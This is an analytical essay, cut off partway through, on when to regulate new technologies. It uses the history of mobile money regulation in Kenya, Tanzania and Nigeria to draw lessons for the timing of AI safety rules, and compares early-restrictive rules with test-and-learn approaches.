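# When to Regulate a New Technology: Mobile Money in Kenya and Tanzania, and the Timing of AI Safety Rules

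## The timing problem and how mobile money works

Governments have to decide when to write binding rules for a new technology. They can write general rules before the technology is widely used (ex ante rules). Or they can let a service operate under conditions, monitor it, and base the general rules on what they observe, which regulators call test-and-learn. Lawmakers now face this choice over artificial intelligence (AI). AI rules are so recent that there is little evidence about their effects, while mobile money has a longer record.

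Mobile money is electronic value that people hold and send by phone, without a bank account. They buy it and cash it out through local agents. Kenya and Tanzania let phone companies launch it in the late 2000s under short conditional letters and passed full laws years later. Nigeria and some other countries wrote restrictive rules first. In *The State of the Industry Report on Mobile Money 2026*, written for the mobile operators' association GSMA, Storchi (2026) counts 347 services in 102 countries, with 593 million accounts in use each month and about $2.1 trillion in transactions during 2025. Adoption is very uneven. In *Mobile Money*, Suri, Aker and colleagues (2023) report rates of 67% for Kenya and 9% for Nigeria. The two countries differ in many ways besides their rules, so this gap alone does not show which approach to regulation works better.

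### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British historian of science, gave the timing problem its standard form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's harms, people have to know that the harms exist or will come, and be able to change the technology. Collingridge observed that they seldom have both the knowledge and the ability at once. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it. By the time the effects are plain, control has become "costly and slow". *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) retells his example of the car. In 1908, people could easily have changed how they built and used cars, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today the damage is obvious, but it is hard to change how people build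 and use cars.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would help. Someone making decisions about cars in 1908 could not have listed the possible outcomes, let alone estimated their probabilities. He advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply and undone at little cost. Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, list what this involves: continuous monitoring, small steps, several technical options kept open, and low fixed costs where the cost of a remedy can't be known in advance. The same advice counts against projects with long lead times, very large units and specialised infrastructure. Collingridge's examples included nuclear power and the US space shuttle.

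Croy objects that keeping a technology correctable costs money, and that early on nobody can tell how much to spend. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have estimated the cost of monitoring it. If the mistakes turn out to be trivial, the money spent on being able to reverse them is wasted. Collingridge conceded that flexibility is expensive. So a regulator who follows his advice still needs some forecast, if only of how bad the mistakes might be. Croy thinks such a forecast is possible, to a degree, for most technologies.

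That forecast can be better for some technologies than for others. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, separates the knowledge that regulators need from their capacity to act on it, and finds the dilemma much milder in some cases than in others. A new technology may do harm in a well-understood way, as when a new industrial process emits a familiar pollutant. Nuclear power is harder to analyse, but strict control is practical because most of the risk comes from a small number of facilities with competent operators. Parson puts AI among the hard cases, along with nanotechnology and synthetic biology, because the term covers a loose set of capabilities whose effects depend heavily on how people use them.

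Both halves of the dilemma appear in current writing on AI, and people who accept the dilemma can evidently draw quite different policies from it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI development, even if they come to agree that they should, because AI chips are spreading to more countries and companies are racing to automate AI research. It recommends acting early to keep options open. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of experts on European policy, one participant said that many people saw the AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, as rushed and too early, even though it took years to draft. Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, cite Collingridge to defend the Act, arguing that it comes early and includes ways to adjust it.

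### When, how strict, and for whom

Part of the confusion is that "early" and "late" regulation each combine three choices: when a government sets binding rules, how strict it makes them, and whom it allows to enter the market. A central bank could issue a regulation before the first mobile money service opens but require only registration and a monthly report, which would be early and light. Another could leave the market unregulated for seven years and then impose the capital requirements of a bank, which would be late and strict.

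Strict rules can also be temporary. In the 1970s, biologists paused early experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material spliced together from different organisms) while experts assessed the danger, then resumed them under tighter laboratory procedures. Parson counts this, with some hesitation, as a success. An early, strict measure like this may be easier to correct than a permissive one that lets a large industry grow up around a mistake.

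The question of who may offer mobile money is easily confused with the question of when to regulate it. Under a bank-led model, a bank must run the service or hold the customer relationship. *‘Leapfrogging’* (Aron 2017) compares ten countries on this and other points. Pakistan's regulator authorised only banks, so the phone company Telenor worked through a bank that it owned. Kenya authorised the phone company itself. Tanzania and Uganda took an intermediate approach, in which a phone company could run the service but needed a licensed bank as its partner. The central bank addressed its letter of no objection to that partner bank, undertaking not to block a named service that met stated conditions.

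Suppose a country regulates mobile money early and its rules bar phone companies from the market. If mobile money then stalls, the stall alone is not enough to tell whether the early timing or the ban caused it.

### One transfer, step by step

A worker in Nairobi might want to send 1,000 shillings (about $15 in 2008) to a parent in western Kenya. According to a study that Aron cites, sending it through M-Pesa, the phone company Safaricom's service, cost two-fifths as much as using the post office and one-fifth as much as sending it by bus.

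Agents, who are usually shopkeepers with another business such as groceries or airtime, must first stock up on electronic value. GSMA's *MMU Mobile Money 101* (2013) describes how an agent takes cash to a bank and buys electronic value with it. Suri and colleagues report that a new agent in Kenya had to buy about $1,000 worth. The cash goes into a trust account, a bank account that holds cash equal to all the electronic balances outstanding. The operator cannot use this money for itself, and in Kenya the interest goes to charity.

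The worker registers with an identity document and hands 1,000 shillings in cash to a nearby agent (agent A). The agent keeps the cash and moves 1,000 shillings of electronic value from the agent's own account to the worker's. The worker then opens a menu on the phone and enters the parent's number, the amount and a PIN. The operator's computers move the amount from the worker's balance to the parent's, and the parent gets a text message. The parent then visits another agent (agent B), sends the electronic value to that agent's account, and receives cash.

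No cash has moved across the country, so agent A now has too much cash and too little electronic value, and agent B has the reverse. Agent A deposits the extra cash at the bank in exchange for new electronic value, while agent B sells some electronic value back for cash. One study that Suri and colleagues cite found that agents did this almost daily. The table shows both agents' balances in shillings, ignoring fees and assuming each agent starts with 5,000 in cash and 5,000 in electronic value.

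| After this step | Worker's electronic balance | Parent's electronic balance | Agent A: cash / electronic | Agent B: cash / electronic | Trust account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Worker hands over cash | 1,000 | 0 | 6,000 / 4,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Worker sends the money | 0 | 1,000 | 6,000 / 4,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Parent takes out cash | 0 | 0 | 6,000 / 4,000 | 4,000 / 6,000 | 10,000 |
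| Agents rebalance | 0 | 0 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 5,000 / 5,000 | 10,000 |

In every row, the electronic balances add up to the 10,000 shillings in the trust account. A bank lends out much of what its depositors bring in, whereas a mobile money operator leaves customers' money in the trust account and earns its income from fees. Customers in Kenya deposit money for free but pay to send or withdraw it. According to Aron, the withdrawal charge ranges from about 0.5% for large sums to 20% for the smallest. The full backing of customers' balances is the main argument for lighter rules than a bank's, since an operator that never lends customers' money cannot lose it on bad loans.

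### What a regulator would worry about

Customers could still lose money if the trust account fell short of the balances it is supposed to back, or if the bank holding it failed. Aron points out that if the deposit insurer caps its payout per account, thousands of customers who share one pooled account may together get only the protection of a single depositor.

Fraud can come from strangers who impersonate customers, from the operator's staff, or from agents. In a Ghanaian study that Suri and colleagues describe, agents overcharged in 27% of transactions. Criminals could also launder money through accounts in false names, so regulators require identity checks and often cap transactions and balances. When Suri and colleagues wrote, Kenya's caps were about $700 for a transaction and $1,000 for a balance. System failures, such as a network outage or a corrupted record, can cut people off from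 their savings. A village agent who runs out of cash can do the same on a smaller scale.

Bank supervisors knew nearly all of these dangers before anyone sent money by phone. Mobile money is therefore close to Parson's milder case, in which a new technology can cause harm in familiar ways. Regulators had a fair idea of what to monitor from the first day, and a better one than AI regulators have.

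### Lock-in, information gaps and capture

A regulator that knows what to watch for may still be unable to wait safely, partly because of lock-in, in which a technology, a market or a rule becomes increasingly hard to change as others build on it. A payment network reaches ignition when it has enough users and agents to grow by itself, and after that each new user makes it harder for the others to leave. Surveys that Suri and colleagues cite found that more than 90% of sampled Kenyan households had an M-Pesa account by 2014. A household that switched to a small rival would have lost its easy link to almost everyone it sent money to. Rules also become harder to change. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026), in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, warn that detailed requirements for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law. The extreme case of lock-in is irreversibility,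 when nobody can undo a deployment or the harm it did.

Regulators also face an information gap, because a company knows more about its technology than they do. A mobile money operator can look up every balance on its system, while the central bank receives reports. Aron notes that the central bank needs the capacity to verify those reports and to check that the trust funds are adequate. Without that capacity, a shortfall could grow for months before anyone outside the company noticed. Test-and-learn depends on this capacity more than ex ante rules do, because the regulator is supposed to base later rules on what it has seen.

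Regulatory capture occurs when rules or enforcement shift toward the interests of the regulated industry. When M-Pesa began to grow, several Kenyan banks lobbied the central bank to restrict it. Suri and colleagues write that the banks largely failed after an audit found few problems. If they had succeeded, a rule presented as consumer protection would have shielded them from a cheaper competitor. Capture can happen without bribery. Carvão and colleagues cite the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that firms with a great deal at stake will press harder than a public whose interests are scattered. They add that a regulator's dependence on industry expertise can have the same effect. Capture can lead to early rules as well as delay, because an established firm may want rules that keep rivals out, while a newcomer may want none until it is too big to restrain.

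### What each kind of evidence can show

Several kinds of evidence bear on timing, and they answer different questions. Case histories show who decided what, in which order and why, but they cannot show how Kenya would have fared under Nigeria's rules. Suri and colleagues say that the causes of success are hard to identify, and they mention Safaricom's large market share as a likely contributor. Statistical comparisons cover many more countries but, as Aron observes of one 35-country study, an index of regulation may reflect the written law rather than how it is applied, and may pick up other features of a country that help or hinder mobile money. Household studies can measure quite precisely how the service affected people once they had it, which helps show what people lose through delay, but not whether a given rule caused any delay. Economic models can be used to calculate when waiting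 for information is worthwhile, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions about how large the harm could be and how fast a regulator learns. The record of AI laws is the most direct evidence for AI, but so far it covers the shortest period.

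## Case histories of Kenya and Tanzania

M-Pesa began as a way to repay small loans. In 2005 the British phone company Vodafone, a part-owner of Safaricom, won a grant from Britain's aid agency for a pilot in Kenya with one commercial bank and two microfinance lenders. The Central Bank of Kenya (2009) later recalled in a public notice that the commercial bank had asked for official permission first. The regulator therefore knew the technology before it had to decide on a national launch. The phone system was hard to connect to the lenders' records. The team then turned to something many Kenyans already did, sending money from the city to relatives in the countryside.

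### Kenya: seven months from proposal to launch

The fullest account of the approval is *Enabling mobile money transfer* (2010), a case study from the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, which is itself a network of central banks. Consultants produced it in close collaboration with Kenya's central bank. Safaricom proposed the money transfer service to the central bank in August 2006, two months after the release of a national survey showing that only 19% of Kenyans had bank accounts and 38% used no financial service of any kind. The officials who read the proposal therefore had a reason to want the service to work.

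In September the central bank asked for more information. Staff from its supervision, legal, payments and research departments watched a demonstration and asked the company whether M-Pesa was a banking business, whether criminals could use it to launder money, and what could go wrong with the technology. Safaricom answered in December with a detailed programme for reducing the risks. That month Consult Hyperion, a consultancy specialising in electronic payments, assessed the system. The central bank reviewed the proposal internally in January 2007 and issued its letter of no objection in February. The service launched in March.

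Consult Hyperion tested the encryption on the SIM card, the security of the servers and the backup arrangements. It also checked that the system recorded every transaction, so that the central bank could later request accurate data. M-Pesa passed every test. But Consult Hyperion had developed the M-Pesa software. A developer knows its own system well, but it has a commercial interest in finding the system sound and may miss the same faults it missed while building it. The central bank's other technical evidence, the demonstration and the risk programme, came from Safaricom, so most of what the bank learned about the technology came from the companies involved.

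The legal question stayed in-house. Kenya's Banking Act defined banking as taking deposits from the public that are repayable on demand or after a set period, running current accounts with cheques, and lending or investing the money at the taker's own risk. The central bank's lawyers concluded that M-Pesa was not banking, for three reasons:

- Customers exchanged cash for electronic value that stayed under their control. Agents paid for their stock of electronic value in advance, so neither the customers nor Safaricom took on credit risk.
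- Safaricom would not lend customers' money or use it in its business, since all of it would sit in the trust account.
- Customers would earn no interest on their balances, and Safaricom would earn none on the pool.

The argument about customers' control is the most open to dispute, since a balance that can be turned into cash at any time is very like a deposit repayable on demand. Muthiora (2015) gives the central bank's answer in *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Kenya*, a study for the operators' association GSMA. The bank's position was that the agent swapped cash for the same amount of electronic value, much as in a purchase, and did not accept the cash on a promise to repay it. The arguments about lending and interest are stronger, and both depend on the trust account.

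### A letter from a regulator unsure of its powers

The lawyers had decided that M-Pesa was not banking, so the Banking Act gave the central bank no authority over it. A 2003 amendment to the Central Bank of Kenya Act made the bank responsible for promoting the regulation of payment systems, but nobody had tested whether this covered companies that were not banks. A draft bill would have settled the matter, but Parliament gave it low priority. Three years later, Gerald Nyaoma, the central bank director responsible for M-Pesa, still told a workshop in Lagos that the bank had "no direct authority to regulate" (Nyaoma, 2010, slides for *Mobile Payments Regulatory Framework Perspectives in Kenya*).

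According to the Alliance for Financial Inclusion, this doubt was the reason the central bank decided not to interfere with the launch. It meant at first only to tell Safaricom that the service would come under the payments law once Parliament passed one. Safaricom wanted more certainty, because Vodafone had invested heavily, and the acting governor agreed to write a short letter. So the company pressed for the document that set conditions on it. The conditions were broad:

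- Safaricom had to protect customers against fraud, loss of money, loss of privacy and poor service.
- The system had to include adequate measures against money laundering.
- Safaricom had to keep proper records and supply them to regulators in whatever form they required.
- M-Pesa had to obey all existing laws on its dealings with agents and customers.

The precise limits were caps on transfers, which the Alliance for Financial Inclusion gives as 35,000 shillings (about $450) per transaction and 50,000 shillings ($650) per day. Muthiora writes that customers could make two transfers of the largest size in a day, which would total 70,000 shillings, so at least one of these accounts is wrong about the daily limit. Safaricom also sent the central bank monthly returns on volumes and use, starting in June 2007, when M-Pesa had 175,000 customers and 577 agents. The company went back for approval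 before each extension of the service, such as salary payments and school fees in 2008.

Some of these terms went further than Kenyan law did. According to Nyaoma's slides, the rules against money laundering covered only banks, and a broader act received assent on the last day of 2009. For almost three years, a sentence in the central bank's letter and Vodafone's company policy served in place of a statute. The central bank could have withdrawn its letter if Safaricom broke the terms, and it supervised the bank that held the trust account, but its power to compel Safaricom itself was uncertain. Safaricom probably kept to the terms because it valued the central bank's goodwill.

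"Light-touch" is therefore a poor description of what Kenya did before launch. The central bank was late to regulate, since it set no general rules, and liberal about entry, since it let in a phone company. It was only partly strict. The letter was short and vague, but the requirement to hold every shilling of customers' money in trust was tighter than anything a bank faces.

### The audit of December 2008

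By November 2008 M-Pesa had 4.5 million active customers, and it soon had more customers than all of Kenya's banks combined. But it moved only 167 billion shillings in 2008, about 0.7% of the value that passed through the four main payment systems the central bank tracked.

In early December the acting finance minister, John Michuki, publicly ordered the central bank to audit M-Pesa. "I don't know whether M-Pesa will end up well," he said. Banks had been complaining for months that a company that was not a bank could handle the public's money without a bank's regulatory costs, and could do so through agents, which the law did not let banks use. Some banks also had to stock more cash at remote branches because M-Pesa agents made withdrawals there.

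A good deal of lobbying lay behind the complaint. Brookings' *Mobile Wars and Political Barriers to Entry* says that bank chief executives asked the central bank's governor, Njuguna Ndung'u, to stop M-Pesa in 2007. In late 2008 they reportedly went to Michuki and compared it to a pyramid scheme, which was frightening because one had recently collapsed in Kenya. The writer had co-authored a paper with Ndung'u and was hardly neutral, and part of the story rests on unnamed newspaper sources. Still, the commentary also criticizes Safaricom, which took its own safety warnings to politicians when Equity Bank won approval in 2014 for a thin SIM card that would let it offer phone banking on its own.

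The banks' complaint about agents was justified. Parliament addressed it in 2009 by loosening the rules for banks, changing the Banking Act so that they could use agents too. The central bank issued guidelines the next year.

Kenya's Ministry of Finance (2009) announced on 24 January 2009, about six weeks after Michuki's order, that the audit had found M-Pesa safe and reliable. The ministry described the trust deed, which required balances to be fully backed and gave each customer a claim on the fund. It added that the average customer had left only 203 shillings, less than $3, in the system in August 2008, which it took as proof that people were not treating M-Pesa as a bank account.

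In its audit, the central bank was in effect reviewing its own decision, and it relied on the same legal opinion and the same assessment by Consult Hyperion. One of the ministry's arguments, that operational risks were "minimal if not non existent" because Vodafone was a reputable multinational, was reassurance rather than a finding. By this stage, closing the service would also have cut off about five million people, so the government would have found it hard to act on a bad result.

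The exercise did improve supervision. The Alliance for Financial Inclusion reports that the call for an audit raised questions that the original review had missed. The central bank began regularly monitoring how long customers left money in their accounts, how Safaricom handled complaints, and how M-Pesa's total value compared with that of the large interbank system. Only 1.6% of accounts had been unused for more than 30 days, and these held an average of 1,468 shillings (about $19). This account conflicts with Muthiora's, which lists reports on inactive funds among the safeguards that existed "from the beginning". If the Alliance is right, some of what the regulator learned under test-and-learn came from a political attack that rival firms had encouraged, rather than from its own plan.

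### The survey of users

The central bank's other defence was a September 2008 survey it had commissioned with FSD Kenya, a Kenyan development trust. More than 80% of users were happy with the service. They sent about $25 at a time, roughly twice a month, and their most common complaint was that agents ran out of cash.

The survey covered 3,000 households, almost half of which used M-Pesa, according to MIT's *The Adoption and Impact of Mobile Banking in Kenya*, a page about the research of Tavneet Suri, who helped to lead the survey. The satisfaction figures therefore come from perhaps 1,300 to 1,500 households, and the Alliance for Financial Inclusion overstates the sample when it describes more than 3,000 M-Pesa customers. The sample is still respectable, but a survey of existing users leaves out anyone who had tried the service and given up.

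About 70% of these early users already had bank accounts, so most were not the people the policy was meant for. *Mobile Payments in Kenya* (2009), a summary by CGAP, a financial inclusion group based at the World Bank, adds that they used M-Pesa alongside their bank accounts. It recommended monitoring agents more closely, without waiting for users to complain, and improving the complaints process. According to the Center for Global Development's *M-PESA Reaching Poorer People* (2010), the share of users without a bank account rose from 25% to 50% in the ten months after the first survey round. A regulator that relied on the 2008 results would soon have had outdated information about the users it was protecting.

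### Zain's complaint

Zain, Kenya's second phone company, launched a money transfer service called Sokotele in 2007, but it failed. In October 2008 Zain's partner bank applied for approval of a replacement, Zap. When months passed without an answer, Zain claimed that the central bank was favouring Safaricom because of its large market share. IT News Africa's *Zain Kenya contemplates legal action over Zap license* (2009) reports that Zain's chief executive, Rene Meza, called the reasons for the delay unclear and spoke of going to court. Two days after his complaint, the Treasury took out a newspaper advertisement endorsing M-Pesa.

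Meza had given a plainer explanation in December. Capital FM's *Zain to re launch Sokotele* reports him saying that the launch was delayed because Zain had not yet met all of the central bank's requirements. The dates also do not suggest that Zap faced a harsher review than M-Pesa. Zap launched in February 2009, four months after the application, while M-Pesa had taken seven months from proposal to launch. Computerwoche's *Zain launches mobile money transfer service in East Africa* reports that the matter ended when the partner bank, Standard Chartered, filed the papers needed to settle the central bank's concerns.

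Zain had better grounds on the question of who could apply. The Central Bank of Kenya (2009) said in a statement of 26 January that it did not regulate phone companies, had "no direct relationship whatsoever" with Zain, and was dealing only with the bank that had applied. Yet two years earlier it had addressed its letter to Safaricom, and two days before the statement the finance ministry had written that Safaricom itself sought the authorisation. Muthiora describes M-Pesa's application as a joint one from Safaricom, Vodafone and the Commercial Bank of Africa, which may explain some of the confusion. But with no published rules, a newcomer could not look up whether it or its bank should apply, or what would count as a sufficient answer.

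Muthiora reports that the central bank used the same template and terms for later letters, and Kenya had six mobile money services by the end of 2010. But these terms helped Zain less in 2009 than they had helped Safaricom in 2007, because by 2009 Safaricom already had about five million customers. Granting permission case by case gave the first applicant a head start.

### From the letter to a statute in Kenya

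Later in 2009 the governor explained the approach in *Expanding the Financial Services Frontier* (Kimenyi and Ndung'u, 2009), which describes two options for a new product that existing law does not cover. A government can keep the product out until it has passed a law, which may take so long that it stifles the innovation. Or it can let the product in and legislate afterwards, which widens access but may threaten financial stability. Kenya took the second option and added continuous monitoring. The central bank had accepted in its January notice that regulation "generally lags behind innovation", while Kimenyi and Ndung'u insist that oversight must not lag. The two statements are consistent if monitoring has to start on the first day but the law can come later.

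Kenya's payments law came later than the government intended. In January 2009 the finance ministry expected to put the payments bill before Parliament soon, and a year later the Alliance for Financial Inclusion expected regulations on electronic payments during 2010. The bill lapsed when the parliamentary session ended. Parliament passed the National Payment System Act in 2011, but the government announced its commencement only in March 2014, and the detailed regulations followed on 15 August 2014, more than seven years after launch. Some of what people praise as Kenya's patient observation was therefore ordinary legislative delay.

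According to Muthiora, the 2014 regulations wrote existing practice under the letters into law. Operators had to keep customers' money in trust at a bank with a strong rating, could not lend or invest it, and answered for their agents' actions. The central bank gained formal powers to inspect and enforce. New provisions responded to problems that had since appeared. Operators had to set up a complaints procedure within six months of opening, give seven days' notice of changes in fees, and stop tying agents to exclusive contracts.

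By March 2014 Kenya had 26.2 million mobile money accounts, and the central bank was anxious not to disrupt the companies that provided them. It let phone companies keep running mobile money as an internal division, although many other countries require a separate company. That may have been a sensible choice on its merits, but the central bank was also fitting its rules to a market that had grown while it regulated by letter.

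### Tanzania: letters to the banks

The phone companies Vodacom and Zantel approached the Bank of Tanzania in 2008. *Enabling Mobile Money Policies in Tanzania* (di Castri and Gidvani, 2014), another study for GSMA, reports that officials there knew how Kenya had handled M-Pesa and intended to take a similar path. Because the regulator could watch M-Pesa's first year in Kenya, and Vodacom was bringing in a product that had already succeeded, Tanzania was not an independent second trial of the approach.

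Accounts of the Bank of Tanzania's legal powers conflict, even within that study. In the foreword, the governor, Benno Ndulu, writes that a 2006 amendment gave the bank power over non-banks offering payment services, and that it used guidelines from 2007 to let phone companies offer them. According to the main text, the power came from a 2003 amendment, and the guidelines dealt only with risk management at banks and other financial institutions. Pathways Commission's *Tanzania* (2019), from an Oxford-based commission on technology and development, gives the same account as the foreword, but Ndulu contributed to it too. In both versions, the bank had no payments statute on which to base general regulations.

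The Bank of Tanzania worked around the gap in the law by addressing its letters to the phone companies' partner banks. It already supervised those banks, so it could hold them responsible whatever the law said about phone companies. Vodacom and Zantel launched in 2008, Zain in 2009 and Tigo in 2010.

The letters are not public. di Castri and Gidvani understand that the terms were similar for every service, and they were much more specific than Kenya's four conditions. A company had to present its service to the Bank of Tanzania, obtain a licence from the telecoms regulator and submit a plan for managing risks. It had to keep all customers' money in a trust account at its one partner bank, and the trustee had to be a separate company with independent directors. It had to report the number and value of transactions and the balance of the trust account every month. Other terms covered consumer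 protection, transaction limits and the use of interest.

The rules on agents were similarly detailed. An ordinary agent had to be a registered company with at least five outlets, two of them in rural areas, and invest about $1,480 in each. Tanzania had no national identity card, so customers could register with a voter card, a passport or an employee card. They could move up to about $30,750 a year if the agent kept a copy of the document, but only about $1,045 if the agent could not. The higher limit gave customers a reason to identify themselves properly, and people without access to a photocopier could still join.

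The interim terms did not settle who should benefit from the interest on the trust accounts. The money in the accounts was safe throughout, but by February 2014, when they held about $156 million, customers had received none of the interest that had built up since 2008. The governor then instructed operators to apply to use the interest in ways that directly benefited customers.

### From the letters to a statute in Tanzania

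By 2010 Tanzania had four services and more than 10 million registered customers, and the Bank of Tanzania judged that letters to individual banks no longer gave the market enough certainty. Officials went to the Philippines that year to study its rules. In March 2012 the central bank published draft regulations that kept the letters for phone companies. Operators and GSMA sent detailed comments, and in April a group of regulators from other countries reviewed the text. The second draft, in May, replaced the letters with licences. It required phone companies to run mobile money through wholly owned subsidiaries, and allowed no more than 25% of an operator's trust money to be held in any one bank.

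That limit is an example of a rule changing with experience, or at least with scale. The letters had confined each operator to a single bank, which made supervision simple while balances were small. Once balances grew, a service could have lost all its money if its bank failed.

Parliament then had to pass a payments act before the rules could be made final. di Castri and Gidvani expected the act early in 2014, but it passed in 2015. Regulations on electronic money followed the same year, seven years after the first launch. According to Pathways Commission, the act put the lessons of the letter period into law by requiring licensed subsidiaries, full backing of balances and strict identity checks. Tanzania's banks, too, had protested that unregulated phone companies were unfair competition. Ndulu recalls that they dropped their objections when they began to use agents themselves.

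Mobile money grew slowly in Tanzania at first, compared with Kenya, and then very fast. Ndulu writes in the foreword that under 1% of adults had access to mobile financial services in 2008 and that 43% were actively using them in September 2013. These are different measures, and access had reached 90% by the later date. The 43% also looks too high, because it comes from dividing the Bank of Tanzania's count of 9.86 million active users that month by the adult population, and some people used more than one service and may have been counted twice. A household survey published in 2013 found a mobile money user in just 35% of households, which is still fast growth for a service that hardly existed in 2008. Part of the gap between 35% and 43% may be growth since the survey, but some double counting is likely.

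### The two countries side by side

| | Kenya | Tanzania |
|---|---|---|
| First approach to the central bank | Before the 2005–06 pilot; August 2006 for the national launch | 2008 |
| First letter | February 2007 | 2008 |
| Addressed to | The phone company | Its partner bank |
| Central bank's power over non-banks | Doubtful and untested | Disputed between accounts |
| Style of conditions | Four broad conditions, plus caps and monthly returns | Detailed terms on trust money, agents, identity checks, limits and monthly data |
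| Customers' money | Fully backed, in trust | Fully backed, in trust at one bank |
| Services by the end of 2010 | Six | Four |
| Payments act | Passed 2011, in force 2014 | 2015 |
| Detailed regulations | August 2014 | 2015 |
| Structure required of phone companies | Separate division is enough | Separate subsidiary |
| Active use | 59% of adults (used within 30 days, March 2014) | 43% of adults (used within 90 days, September 2013) |

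The percentages in the last row are not directly comparable, since a 90-day window counts more people as active than a 30-day one does.

### How much weight the histories can bear

Nearly all of this history comes from people with a stake in it. GSMA represents phone companies, and both of its studies carry a foreword by the governor whose policy they praise. Staff at the central banks and the operators commented on the drafts. Bankable Frontier Associates, the consultancy that wrote the Alliance's case study, also drafted payment guidelines for Kenya's central bank, according to *M-Pesa* (Ndung'u, 2017). The later studies cite the earlier ones, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

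The bias is clearest in how the sources assign credit. Ndung'u writes that the central bank's lawyers developed the trust account, whereas the finance ministry's 2009 statement describes the trust deed as a document presented to the central bank for review. Kimenyi and Ndung'u, writing while Ndung'u was in charge of that oversight, call prudent oversight the primary factor in M-Pesa's success. Such claims are less reliable than dates and official notices from the period, or admissions that embarrass the people making them, such as the central bank's doubts about its own authority and the gaps that the audit exposed. The banks and Zain, which might have told the story differently, appear mainly in newspaper quotations. A peer-reviewed article, *Beyond the neoliberal-statist divide on the drivers of innovation*, instead looks for the explanation in Kenya's political settlement, meaning the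 balance of power among its leading groups.

Even a perfectly neutral history could not separate the effect of the letters from the effects of Safaricom's dominance or the heavy flow of money from city to village, because there is no second Kenya for comparison. But a history can disprove general claims, and the cases of Kenya and Tanzania show that a mobile money market can grow before it has a full statute and that permission without a statute can still involve review.

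If the central bank had insisted on a payments law first, and Parliament had moved no faster than it did, M-Pesa would have waited until 2011 at the earliest and perhaps until 2014. That estimate is uncertain, because Parliament might have hurried if a popular service had depended on the bill, or might never have passed it without millions of users to protect. Kenya's microfinance law offers some support for the pessimistic view, since Ndung'u recalls that it took so long that lenders obtained full bank licences to start operating.

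He also recounts that in the 1980s the Kenyan government promoted non-bank financial institutions to reach poor households, under rules that were too loose. Within five years the institutions had collapsed or been taken over by big banks, and many poor Kenyans lost their savings. Those institutions were financial intermediaries, whereas Safaricom could not use the money in its trust account. Two episodes twenty years apart prove little, but they suggest that the strict rule about customers' money mattered more to M-Pesa's safety than its regulators' patience did. Kimenyi and Ndung'u did not recommend patience to every country, and wrote that those without the capacity to supervise their payment systems "would be ill advised to allow new technologically-driven financial products".

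## Case histories of countries that restricted mobile money first

Nigeria's central bank wrote general rules before anyone in the country had launched a mobile money service. It published its framework in 2009, two years after M-Pesa opened in Kenya, and began taking licence applications in 2010. Ezechukwu (2021), in *Regulating Innovation for Financial Inclusion*, describes how closely the framework prescribed business models, technology and operating arrangements. The framework also barred phone companies from running a service, and most of the later argument has been about that restriction.

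### Nigeria: no phone company in the lead

Emmanuel Obaigbona, head of the payments system at Nigeria's central bank, presented the framework at a workshop in Lagos in January 2010. His *Regulatory Framework for Mobile Payments Services in Nigeria* (2010) set out three arrangements. A bank could run a service alone, a bank could lead a group of partners, or another company could lead with the central bank's approval. The third arrangement let in non-banks such as payment processors, although writers often call the model bank-led. Phone companies could carry the messages and join as partners, but they could not lead under any of the three.

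Obaigbona admitted that the ban was the most controversial part of the framework. One reason he gave for it was that the central bank and the telecoms regulator had not yet settled their overlapping responsibilities, and it would last until they had. He also worried about fair access. A phone company with wide coverage could block other payment companies from reaching its customers, or give their messages lower priority than its own.

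In 2013 an unnamed central bank official said more bluntly that phone companies had nearly 90 million customers and banks only 15 million, so letting the phone companies in would have "inadvertently given them the national economy". GSMA, the operators' association, quoted the remark from a newspaper interview in *What could we learn from Nigeria barring MNOs* (MNOs are mobile network operators). GSMA was campaigning against the ban, but the remark fits Obaigbona's point about large networks.

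In other respects the framework was fairly lenient. Customers could open a basic account with just a name and a phone number, but they could send no more than 3,000 naira (about $20) at a time with such an account. Operators of prepaid accounts had to hold the full value of their customers' balances at a licensed deposit-taking institution, much as Safaricom did in Kenya.

About 40 companies applied for licences in Nigeria and 18 received provisional approval, according to Ezechukwu. Each had three months to build a platform and run a pilot, whereas M-Pesa's pilot had lasted a year. Only two met the deadline. By 2014 the central bank had issued 21 licences, but many of the non-banks could not afford to build agent networks, and the few that opened probably lacked brands that customers trusted. In a 2016 survey, 76% of Nigerians were unfamiliar with mobile money and 98.7% had never registered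 for it or used it. The International Monetary Fund's *Use of Financial Services* shows 426 transactions per 1,000 adults in 2017, or less than one for every two adults.

Phone companies had the outlets and name recognition that these licensees lacked. A 2015 mapping survey found 8,533 phone company outlets across the country. The ban is therefore the most likely explanation for the slow start, but not the only one. An IMF paper on Nigeria lists missing identity documents, distrust of providers and long distances to the nearest bank or agent, and adds that more than three-quarters of people did not know about services such as mobile money. Some of these causes overlap with the ban, since a phone company would probably have advertised heavily and recruited more agents.

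### Nigeria's late opening and late growth

The central bank first tried to use phone companies' shops without letting the companies provide mobile money themselves. In 2015 it created a licence for "super-agents", which let phone companies manage networks of agents for other firms' services but not hold electronic money. By 2018 it had conceded in a revised strategy that restrictive policies had kept mobile money from taking off. That October it published draft guidelines for payment service banks, a new kind of bank that can take deposits and move money but cannot lend. Phone companies could own one through a subsidiary. In September 2019 the central bank gave provisional approval to three, two of them controlled by phone companies.

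The table compares annual mobile money transactions per adult in Nigeria and Ghana, using IMF survey data that measure both countries the same way.

| Year | Nigeria | Ghana |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| 2014 | 0.3 | 7 |
| 2016 | 0.4 | 32 |
| 2018 | 0.8 | 81 |
| 2020 | 6 | 151 |
| 2022 | 15 | 255 |
| 2023 | 81 | 335 |
| 2024 | 126 | 389 |

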